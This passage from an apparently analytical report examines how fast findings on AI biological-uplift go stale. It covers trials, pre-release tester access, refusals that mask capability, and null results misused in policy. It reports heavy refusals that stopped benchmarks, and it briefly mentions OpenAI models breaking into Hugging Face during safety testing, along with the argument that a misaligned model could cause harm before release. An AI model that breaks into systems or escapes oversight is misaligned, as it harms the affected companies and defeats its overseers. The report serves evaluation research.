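A stronger model also doesn't automatically make its user more capable. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who had the same models to help them. On a molecular-biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2 percent and novices with models scored 25.3 percent, but the novices did better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. If users already leave so much of a model's ability unused, a seven-point gain on the index may do little for them. It may also help them a lot if the newer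 model is better at working out what a confused beginner needs, and the index can't be used to tell which of these will happen.

AI appeared to help more in a much smaller laboratory study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* is a pilot by Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make a harmless bacterium produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it.

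With ten people, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about half the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people in the ChatGPT group had finished. The number for the other group is unclear, because the paper describes one additional success, which makes two, but gives a total of three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the exercise as a test of whether such studies are feasible. It is useful for that purpose, but it adds very little to the larger trial's evidence about the size of the effect.

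One of the pilot's findings went out of date before the study was finished. In early trials, the team used a version of ChatGPT that could take in and produce speech and video, and it frequently told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. When the team switched to o1 with its "deep research" mode, the problem seemed to disappear, although users complained that the answers were too long. A paper based on the early sessions would have accurately reported that ChatGPT was bad at explaining laboratory equipment, but this would not have been true of the model available by the time anyone read it.

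### Should the models stay fixed during a trial?

The leading model stays in first place for a median of about seven weeks, so the lead will often change during a two-month trial. Researchers can keep the models they started with or give participants new ones as they come out.

A trial with a fixed set of models measures how much those models helped the participants. A developer needs that measurement to decide what protections to put on a particular system, and other researchers can repeat the trial as long as the developer keeps the old version available. If participants can switch to newer models partway through, the trial measures how much they were helped by whatever was on the market during those weeks. This is closer to the situation of a real attacker, who would presumably switch too, but the result is an average over a mixture of models that people won't use in the same proportions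 again.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 guidelines for such trials, favours keeping the model version fixed during a study. It lists model updates during a study as a threat to internal validity, the ability to attribute a difference between groups to the AI system rather than to something else. It also recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users.

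New model releases seem to pose less of a threat to the main comparison in a randomised trial where both groups work at the same time. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. These releases could have made the two groups differ only by improving AI access, which is what the trial was testing. Their main effect is that "AI access" in the result refers to a set of models that changed during the trial.

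The change in models is a bigger problem for comparisons within the AI group. The researchers opened the five tasks at different times, so participants were more likely to have newer models for the later tasks, and a difference between tasks may partly reflect a difference between models. Participants' belief that AI was helping them also fell between the second week and the eighth, even though GPT-5, the strongest model, arrived in the seventh. If the models had stayed the same, that decline would reflect participants' experience. It might have been steeper without GPT-5, but the data can't show whether it would have been.

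Letting the models change during the trial also did little to keep the study current. GPT-5 was available for at most 12 of the 39 sessions, and it scores 2.9 points above o3, the highest-scoring model on the researchers' list at the start. Even if everyone had switched to GPT-5 on the first day it was available, the average strength of the best available model would have risen by only about 0.9 points over the whole trial. Frontier models then advanced 6.2 points before the paper was published. A team that wants current results would therefore gain much more from publishing faster than from updating the models halfway through.

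The update in the study by Zhang and colleagues mattered even less. Claude Opus 4 scores 143.0 on the index, below the 147.1 of o3, which participants already had. The 11 percent who used Claude Opus 4 were about six people if the figure covers all 57 participants, so it is unsurprising that the study found no significant effect. This result doesn't show that a trial would be unaffected by a clearly better model that most participants switched to.

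The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed have repeatedly run into this conflict. According to the summary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the usual methods for establishing cause and effect fit poorly with AI systems that change quickly and with real-world settings where researchers can't easily control who uses which tools. This can affect the comparison group too. Four of the 76 people in Hong's internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools for help with the study, although excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

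Stricter statistics can make the timing problem worse. The same guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This would reduce false alarms, but a trial would need roughly 60 to 70 percent more participants to have the same chance of detecting an effect. A trial the size of Hong's would need about 250 people instead of 153. A laboratory with a limited number of benches would have to run them in batches, and the last batch would use either models that had fallen months further behind the frontier or different models from the first batch.

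For most think-tank trials, it probably makes sense to fix the models for the main comparison and record which version produced each answer. Both large trials did part of this. Hong and colleagues measured how much participants used each model, and Zhang and colleagues logged every call to a model on their platform. Researchers could also decide beforehand how large an improvement would justify changing the plan. A release like o1, which raised the frontier by six points in a day, is a much better reason to interrupt a trial than one that raises it by 0.3 points.

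When such a model does appear, the cleanest response is to add a group that uses it, with its own randomly assigned comparison group. Splitting the existing participants by the model they happened to use is easier but gives much weaker evidence, because people who switch early are likely to be more skilled or more motivated. There may also be too few participants to split. Only four people in Hong's AI group completed the core sequence, which is too few to compare o3 with GPT-5.

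## Why do think tanks mostly test models that are already public?

Think tanks mostly test public models because few are given access to unreleased ones. Early access would let them stay closer to the frontier, but developers decide who gets it, and they mostly choose government institutes and specialist testing organisations. Testing a public model requires no permission. Anyone can pay to use a hosted model such as ChatGPT, and anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight one.

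In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort early access by how far testers can see into the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, testers can only send the model questions and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings, and white-box access opens all of them and lets testers retrain the model. Outside testers often get only black-box access, and their time ranges from less than a week to more than 20 working days.

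Developers have some good reasons to be careful about giving testers deep access. A tester could leak trade secrets or the weak points of a company's safeguards, and one who works for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Staff also have to set up and supervise the access. Companies can protect themselves with non-disclosure agreements and written rules for the test, and Charnock and colleagues think that methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a single contact person, would deal with most of the remaining risk. That seems right for leaks, but a confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent the delay that a longer test can cause to a release.

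Most of this access is voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

### Who gets early access

In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It doesn't say how many took place before release, and the agreements also cover testing after release. Developers frequently give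 CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and it can test them in classified settings.

Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, each had less than a week of early access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As an example of recent improvement, they cite longer testing periods and access to a model's written reasoning in work by METR, which specialises in how AI systems behave when they act on their own. SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026.

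RAND is the think tank that has come closest to joining this group. Its researchers are working with METR on *Canary*, a project that aims to understand the risks of new systems before release. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, describes it as the first project to use RAND's approach on frontier systems that are still in development. RAND doesn't name any developer that has agreed to take part or any model the project has tested, so it's hard to tell how much access the project has. The project is probably possible in large part because METR already has relationships with developers.

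It's less clear whether any FFRDC gets early access on its own. NIST says that evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, which could give the national laboratories access, but it doesn't name any. A classified test would also help an FFRDC's sponsor more than people who rely on the public literature.

### What refusals hide

When testers wait for a model's release, the public can already use the model by the time they find any danger in it. A public model's safeguards can also prevent testers from seeing what it can do. Developers usually train the model to decline some requests and add separate filters to check its inputs and outputs.

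Refusals can stop a test. The nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the cyber or biology tasks it was given.

A test that the researchers do finish can be just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of SecureBio's test on human pathogens. On the few questions it answered, it did better than the early GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7 percent and refused almost nothing. Opus 4 therefore scores below 10 percent if refusals count as wrong answers and above 64.7 percent if they are left out, but the higher score covers less than a tenth of the questions, which may well be the easier ones. Neither score shows how Opus 4 would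 have done if it had answered the whole test.

Refusals also complicate the comparison between the two best-known early studies. RAND's teams encountered refusals in 2023, even though AI companies had given RAND secure access to the models. OpenAI owned the model it was testing, so its 2024 study could use both GPT-4 and a research version of GPT-4 with fewer refusals. The study randomly assigned 50 experts and 50 students to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and GPT-4. On ten-point scales, GPT-4 raised the experts' average scores by 0.88 for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

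OpenAI's participants did slightly better with a model and RAND's did slightly worse. Refusals could explain the difference, but the tasks, participants and scoring also differed, and chance could explain both results. A better test would give the same task to one group with the ordinary model and another with a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic seems to have tried this in 2024 with Claude 3, in a three-group trial that included both kinds of model. The trial found no significant uplift, but it had only 30 experts, or about ten per group if the groups were equal, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

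### Two different questions

A study of one version of a model often shows either what the public can obtain or what the model can do, but not both.

| Version tested | If it clearly helps people | If the study detects no help |
|---|---|---|
| Public version, safeguards on | The public can get this help now | The model may lack the ability, or its safeguards may have worked |
| Version with safeguards removed | The model has the ability, but the public may not be able to get at it | The model probably lacks the ability, if the study was large enough and used the model well |

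A null result is more informative when the model is tested without safeguards. If a model can't help people even when it answers everything, its public version is unlikely to help them either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that developers who report results only for safeguarded models can make those models look less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

Think tanks can usually test hosted models only with their safeguards in place. These tests can show what people can actually get out of a model, which is what a police force worried about this year's threats needs to know. They don't show what the model could do without safeguards, which someone deciding how strong those safeguards need to be has to know.

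### A study with 527 participants before release

A large human study can be done before a model's release, even though the studies in the previous sections took a long time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a pre-release study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers came from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, whose staff supplied expertise on such weapons.

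They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", each of which seems to have been one person. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 531, for reasons it doesn't explain.) Outside the nuclear part, participants needed at least one relevant college course but couldn't have a completed degree in the field. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- The control group wrote an attack plan using ordinary internet search.
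- The treatment group wrote a plan with the model.
- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another.

This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one, which RAND's study couldn't do. The model seems to have replaced internet search instead of being added to it. A real attacker would have both, so the study may have understated the uplift.

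The first day lasted six hours and the second four, for a total of about 3,900 hours of participants' time. That is not much more than the 2,880 hours available to RAND's 12 main teams. Gupta and colleagues spread the hours over about 44 times as many participants or teams, which makes their averages much more precise. But nobody had more than ten hours to work on a plan, while a RAND team of three had up to 240.

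Grading was probably the larger job. The study produced about 700 plans, counting revised ones separately, and four to six experts scored each without knowing whether the model had been used. The 67 experts therefore averaged roughly 40 to 60 gradings each, and each grading covered several stages of an attack.

The researchers set a strict rule for "material uplift". On at least one measure, the gain had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and be at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear in both new and revised plans. They concluded that only the radiological field met this rule, although their discussion of that result mentions a significant gain only for new plans. They found no material uplift in the biological or nuclear fields. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not the science.

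The model often gave good instructions. Experts rated its help as expert-level in 69 percent of chemical cases and 19 percent of biological ones, but neither field met the rule for material uplift.

Amazon's researchers could also act on what they found. The company added training data aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper doesn't give the number of participants in the retest, and a small retest could have missed a remaining effect.

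Gupta and colleagues didn't name the model, which participants knew only as "FarSite", an alias meant to hide both the system and its developer. The researchers' affiliations suggest it was an Amazon model, but readers can't confirm this or repeat the test. Anonymity also makes it easier to misidentify the model a study tested. At one point the paper describes RAND's 2024 study as a test of GPT-4, although RAND never named its chatbots and the paper's summary table lists them as anonymised.

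The study shows that a large human trial is possible before release. How long such a trial takes is unclear, because the paper gives the length of the sessions but not the time needed for recruitment, grading and analysis. A think tank also can't simply copy the approach, since the people running the test worked for a company that could presumably keep the model available for as long as they needed it.

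Earlier pre-release trials were much smaller. Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had groups of eight to ten people, who spent up to two days on a plan using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without safeguards. Outside contractors supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group, and those with Sonnet 4 about 1.7 times as high, but groups this small leave a lot of room for error. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for the six other developers it covered that July. It seems to count only recent models, since OpenAI, one of the six, had run an earlier trial.

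An outside team might be able to fit a larger trial into a short window if it did the work that doesn't require the model, such as recruiting and grading, before or after. Only 353 of the plans in Gupta's study involved the model, so about 70 participants a day could produce that many in one working week. But the team would have to recruit everyone before it knew the exact testing dates, and it would need a connection to the model that 70 people could use at once.

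### A few days on a shared connection

Testers don't usually get that kind of connection. In July 2026, some of them said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting much less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection that limited how many requests they could send. They quickly hit the cap and couldn't run large or thorough tests before the model came out.

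Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced these problems to the fact that access is voluntary. Because companies don't have to let anyone in, he said, "you have to stay on their good side". SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that companies often define the scope of the test themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on the results. These conditions give testers a reason to soften their findings. They don't prove that any testers have done so, but readers have no good way to check.

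Even fairly generous access can leave gaps. OpenAI turned off the biology filter for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 but didn't remove the refusals trained into the model. The model answered nearly all the questions on some tests, but on another, which involved designing proteins with specialised software, it refused most of the tasks, and SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. Three SecureBio experts also spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. It kept refusing questions about the virus research that two of them specialised in, so they found its knowledge of that field hard to gauge.

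The model refused too many requests for SecureBio to fully measure its ability. Because the filter was off, SecureBio also couldn't tell how well the released product would refuse dangerous requests.

The tested version may also differ from the released one. SecureBio received two successive versions of GPT-5.5 within eight days. In the Amazon study, the developer changed the model because of the test, so the main results describe a system that presumably never reached the public in that form. Such changes are good for safety, but the more extensive they are, the less the test results apply to the released model, which is a problem for anyone who later cites them.

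Early access alone would not make a think tank's published work current. If RAND tested a model in the week before release and then took four months to publish, as it did in 2024, the report would still come out almost four months after the model. The think tank could help sooner by privately telling the developer or a government what the tests had found. That is useful, but it isn't what think tanks are mainly set up to do, and a confidentiality agreement might stop them from saying later whether anyone acted on the findings.

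Some evaluators think even pre-release testing comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that a smart model with bad aims could do harm before release, during training or the company's own tests. He made this argument a week after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. The argument is strong for models that act on their own, but it matters less for biological uplift, where the main worry is what a person does with the model's help. That person usually has to wait for the release.

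### The case for testing public models

A think tank that tests a public model doesn't need the developer's goodwill to start, choose its own questions or publish. It should still check its report for hazardous information, but it can decide for itself what to leave out.

Other researchers can also buy access to the same model and repeat the work, but Charnock and colleagues point out that they need stable access to that version even after newer ones replace it. Open-weight models make this easier because researchers can keep a copy of the version they tested.

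Public models also make it easier to compare companies. RAND (2024) wanted future studies to include more models, which is much simpler when researchers don't have to negotiate separately with each developer. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the nonprofit SecureBio, tested large and small models, both open and closed, on the same set of dangerous biological questions. The least cautious model refused fewer than 10 percent of the questions, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Someone with a week's access to one unreleased model can't tell how unusual its safeguards are without such comparisons.

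Finally, public models are the ones people are using. A result that includes a model's refusals and other limits may be a poor measure of the underlying system, but it fairly describes what an ordinary user would get that month. The case for testing public models is even stronger when the weights are open, because what the system can do and what users can get from it are then nearly the same.

### Open-weight models

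RAND tested several open-weight models in work it described in 2026. Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, said in a RAND interview that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that many capable actors could obtain one and remove its safeguards cheaply. A user with some technical skill can therefore obtain almost everything these models are able to do. A think tank can study both what the models can do and what the public can obtain from them without the developer's help.

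Guerra cautioned that getting information from a model is one small step toward an actual attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make the agent and release it. She described studies like RAND's as snapshots, because nobody can safely test the whole process.

Open-weight models may also give a rough idea of what is coming. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability, and the best open-weight model in its test refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. If that gap holds, an ability testers find today in a closed model with its safeguards removed could be available to almost anyone within the year. The estimate is for general capability, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller. But the estimate is still a good reason for think tanks to care about pre-release results, even when they can't produce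 them.

Testing before release matters most for these models because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall them afterward. If someone finds a problem like the radiological one a month after release, the developer can fix only the next version.

Developers don't seem to account for the extra risks of open-weight models when they test them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a RAND publication, proposed evaluation methods suited to those risks and checked how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the standards applied, and most met none.

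## What does a finding about a superseded model still show?

If an old model clearly did a task, most newer models can probably do it too, since any model that is at least as skilled can. If the old model failed, its failure is only weak evidence about newer models. It shows at most that the old model lacked the necessary skill, which a later model may or may not have. To infer more from the failure, researchers need to know how far short the old model fell and how much its successor has gained.

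The same reasoning can be run backward, to models weaker than the one tested:

| Result for the tested model | A stronger, later model | A weaker, earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| It clearly did the task | Can probably do it too | Unknown |
| It failed in a thorough test | Unknown | Probably couldn't do it either |

The bottom-right cell is useful for old open-weight models that people still run. If a thorough study finds that a 2026 model can't help novices with some task, there is little reason to repeat the study with a weaker model from 2024.

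### What a null result leaves open

Most null results don't even establish that c was below T. The study may have been too small to detect an effect, the participants may not have elicited the model's full capability, or refusals may have hidden information the model could have provided.

The choice of participants can matter more than the choice of model. Mouton and colleagues thought differences in the red teamers' backgrounds, skills and focus probably affected RAND's 2023 results much more than access to a chatbot did. Other teams using the same two chatbots might have produced a different result.

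The way people phrase a request also affects how well a model performs, and not always predictably. In a RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, models that can use software and take several steps on their own, on two specialised biology programs. They varied how much biological detail they gave the agents. More detail helped on some tasks, but on one task many models seemed to do worse with it, probably because the extra information was unrelated to their mistakes. Many of the failures came from mishandled data or trouble working without supervision, and a person working alongside the agent might have caught some of them.

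Too few attempts can also make a model look incapable. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 59 percent chance of failing five attempts in a row. Even ten straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Even a null result that gets past all of this doesn't establish a limit on what the next model can do, and RAND was fairly clear about that in 2024. Mouton and colleagues listed among their key findings that they had not measured the distance between the chatbots' abilities and the knowledge needed to plan an attack, and they advised watching later models. DailyAI, a news site, quoted Mouton as adding that the failure of current models didn't rule out success by future ones. But Walsh quotes RAND's conclusion as "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", which gives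 no date and covers all language models.

### When a success doesn't carry over

If a model has shown an ability, later models can usually do at least as much, but this depends on their being at least as good at that particular task. The early version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested did well on ABC-Bench, a set of computer-based biology tasks, but didn't beat the best existing models. A later model also isn't always stronger, since a developer may release it because it is cheaper or better at coding.

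Safeguards can keep the public from using an ability that a model still has. On SecureBio's index, which combines several biology benchmarks, some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more often. Scores still trend upward overall, even with refusals counted against the models. A user who can get around the safeguards, or who kept an older open-weight model, may still have access to the ability that the newer product seems to lack.

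The floor also applies only to the kind of task tested. Many models in the study by Lee and colleagues scored around 80 percent when asked which program performs a given function. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project and left them to work out which function it needed, and refusals alone didn't explain the drop.

Findings about uplift carry over to newer models less reliably than findings about ability. Uplift is the difference in performance between people who use the model and people who use only the internet, and the internet-only baseline also changes as search engines add AI-written answers.

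Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed how eight developers tested their models for biological risk. They argued that a low benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of the real work. This seems right for a single model at the time of testing, but it makes old results hard to rely on. The low score is easier to interpret but no longer applies once a newer model is released, while the high score still shows only that models can answer the benchmark's questions.

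### Eight models and one missed requirement

RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide*, published on 3 February 2026, is a good test of this reasoning because it covers more than one generation of models. It tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as agents. Each had a simulated connection to a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes short strands of DNA, and had to design strands that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. One target was a harmless fluorescent protein that biologists use as a marker, and the other was a segment of an influenza virus.

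*Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a "generational" divide in the results. Models released before GPT-5, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, consistently overlooked one requirement for joining the strands. The strands would not have assembled properly, though a few lines of code would have fixed the mistake. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro met the requirement and reliably passed every scoring criterion, including expert review.

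GPT-5 came out 77 days after Claude Opus 4. If RAND had tested only Opus 4 and o3 and then taken four months to publish, it would have reported a weakness that the leading model no longer had. Readers would have had little warning of this from the general capability index, on which GPT-5 scores only 2.9 points above o3.

The comparison between generations also makes the older models' failure much easier to interpret. Since some models passed, the task was possible and the scoring method could register a success. RAND's 2024 study had no such check, because neither the chatbot teams nor the internet-only teams wrote a plan good enough to carry out. All eight models also faced the same task and scoring, so the improvement is more likely to come from the models than it would be if the results came from two separately designed studies. And because the researchers could see exactly which requirement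 the older models missed, they could tell that those models were very close to succeeding. Mouton and colleagues hadn't measured how close their models came.

 

The study's only laboratory check complicates the divide between older and newer models. An agent running on o3, one of the older models, designed sequences for the fluorescent protein. A laboratory made the sequences, joined them and put them into bacteria, and the colonies glowed green under ultraviolet light. The agent's laboratory protocol needed only minor changes. This result fits the divide if o3 usually made the mistake but sometimes avoided it, and according to RAND's summary, all eight models designed coherent DNA segments in at least some attempts. A few failed attempts with o3 would have fairly reflected its reliability but understated what it could do.

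Refusals limited what the study could show about the influenza target. Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused every request involving it, and o3 and Opus 4 refused even the harmless protein about half the time. The researchers warned against treating the refusals as effective protection, because they hadn't seriously tried to get around them. GPT-5's success with the harmless protein shows a skill that may well transfer to other sequences, but its refusals show that an ordinary user couldn't get help with the influenza target just by asking.

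The study covers one method of joining DNA, with some of the materials chosen in advance, and doesn't show what a person and an agent could do together. Its laboratory check involved one model and one harmless protein. Still, newer models seem to do at least as well on related work. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in every run of a similar design task, and every model tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks.

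RAND has since compared model generations on existing biology benchmarks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Many tasks were no longer informative. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. An average over all the questions can hide those gains, because scores on the easy questions can't rise any further.

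### Was the early reassurance wrong when people gave it?

Brent and McKelvey argued that assessments of the models available in 2024 were wrong from the start, which is a more serious criticism of an old null result than that it is out of date.

In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, the June preprint of their RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) criticised the people who assess models for assuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. If that were true, a chatbot could supply only the easier part. They also criticised assessors for relying on benchmarks that overlook how AI can help both novices and people who already have some skill.

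Brent and McKelvey challenged the assumption about tacit knowledge by examining the Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, learned largely from online sources, and solved practical problems as they came up. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity (2026)*, another commentary from the University of Virginia, reports their view that his chemistry was easily more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses. They also reviewed earlier efforts to write down how to construct pathogens, and listed "elements of success" that a language model can describe in words, such as getting materials and carrying out procedures.

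They then held conversations with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that the models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

If the findings about the three models are right, some reassurance was already false when it was published. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded in December 2024, when the three models were already public, that the available evidence suggested no meaningful increase in risk from public language models compared with the internet. The findings challenge RAND's 2024 report less directly, because conversations with models from 2024 can't show what two chatbots knew in summer 2023. The criticism of the assumption about tacit knowledge still applies to that report, though, if a reader relied on the assumption to feel safe.

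The age of the three models hardly weakens the argument, although all were more than a year old when RAND published the final version on 31 December 2025. The finding was positive, so stronger successors would, if anything, strengthen the argument.

The main weakness is the inference from accurate instructions to greater risk. Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group, and nobody used the instructions to make anything. The Norwegian had no chatbot, so his success weakens the idea of a tacit-knowledge barrier, but it also suggests that a determined person could make a lot of progress with the internet alone. Brent and McKelvey answer that models increase the number of people who could do such work. That may be true, but one person's success can't show how many others would succeed. Mouton and colleagues mention an opposite case, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological attack failed because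 its members didn't understand the bacterium they were using.

Other critics say the bottleneck is physical work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* treats information as one part of a longer chain, in which no harm happens until someone has made, tested and released a biological agent. Ho and Berg report virologists' point that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, and the reply that quite a few people already have access to such laboratories. They partly agree with Brent and McKelvey about hands-on skill, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above the other obstacles.

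The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which bears most directly on the dispute, found no significant advantage for novices with mid-2025 models. Those models were stronger than the three 2024 models that Brent and McKelvey used, so by the backward reasoning in the table above, the older models probably wouldn't have helped those novices much either. But the trial's margin of error was too wide to make that a firm conclusion, and it didn't test people who already had laboratory skills. Ho and Berg add that such trials may overstate uplift if the practice task is too easy or the researchers provide equipment that an attacker would have to find, and may understate it if participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker.

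On this evidence, Brent and McKelvey were right that nobody should have treated hands-on knowledge as a settled barrier, but they haven't shown that the models of 2024 made a successful attack more likely. "We don't know" would have been a better assessment in 2024 than "no meaningful increase", and it would have held up better since.

### What ages slowly

The parts of a study that depend least on the model tend to stay useful longest. RAND's scenarios, random assignment and scoring scale would work with a new model, and its lesson about how much a team's make-up matters would still apply. A method needs revision when models or participants reach the top of its scale, as has happened with many benchmark questions, or when the model starts doing work the method assigned to people.

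An internet-only baseline contains no model, so a new release can't supersede it. Search engines have changed since 2023, so a baseline from that year may be impossible to collect again. To compare new chatbot scores with old internet-only scores, researchers would need comparable participants and the same task, and ideally the same judges would rescore some of the old plans without knowing their dates. To measure what AI adds today, researchers need a new control group and a clear rule on whether AI-written search results count as "the internet".

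Findings about how people use a model's answers probably become outdated at a moderate pace. RAND's teams went back to ordinary search when a chatbot refused, and many people in Hong's trial never showed the model a picture of their work. Habits like these can last through several model releases, but they need retesting once users have had more practice or the product has changed so much that the old habit no longer applies. For example, whether the user can follow written advice matters less if an agent operates the software itself.

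Physical bottlenecks are the slowest to change, since a better chatbot doesn't make cells grow faster, but they aren't permanent. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, warned that laboratory automation and outsourcing could make equipment and materials easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get past the obstacles that remain. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how GPT-5 was connected to an automated cloud laboratory to improve a method of making proteins. The results were measurable but had significant limits, and a company's own laboratory is very different from what an attacker could use. A finding that novices fail at lab work needs retesting when novices can get a machine or a contractor to do that work for them.

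### One old finding, reworded

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey from August 2025, attributes to a US commission on biotechnology the conclusion that, as of late 2024, AI models "do not meaningfully increase bioweapon risks" compared with what people could already look up. It cites RAND's study, the commission, and a December 2024 review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Only the review is from late 2024, and it relied partly on the commission's statement, which it dates to January 2024. RAND's main teams had finished by early October 2023. The survey's date for the conclusion is more than a year later, but RAND did no new test in that time. The leading score on Epoch AI's index rose by 16.5 points over the same period.

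The date isn't the only thing to correct if the sentence is to describe RAND's evidence. "AI models" should be two unnamed chatbots, with whatever refusals they had at the time. "Bioweapon risks" should be experts' ratings of written plans. "Do not meaningfully increase" should become a statement of what the study found and how large a difference it could have detected. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does something similar for its computer-based biology tests, where it limits the results to performance "under the specified agent and tool configuration". Applied to RAND's study, the same care gives something like this:

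Between August and early October 2023, 12 teams of three people wrote plans for invented biological attacks. All had internet access, and eight could also use one of two unnamed chatbots, at least one of which refused many requests. Experts' ratings of the plans showed no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot. The study was designed to detect a gap of about one point on a nine-point scale. Nobody tried to carry out a plan, and the study didn't measure how much better a chatbot would have to be to make a difference.

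## How have old findings been used in policy debates?

People on both sides of policy debates have cited old tests as if they described current models, usually without giving a test date. The best-documented case begins with RAND's 2023 experiment and ends with a congresswoman's letter against a California AI bill in August 2024. In that case, rewording the finding caused more error than the age of the models did. RAND had failed to detect a difference between attack plans written with and without a chatbot, but about ten months after the tests, a US government agency wrote that no current model offered any uplift.

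### From RAND's experiment to a California bill

The main teams in the study by Mouton and colleagues used their two unnamed chatbots from August to September or early October 2023, and RAND published the results on 25 January 2024. A month later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They defined the marginal risk of open-weight models as the danger these models add to what people can already do with closed models or a web search. They concluded that existing research was insufficient to measure this risk for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons.

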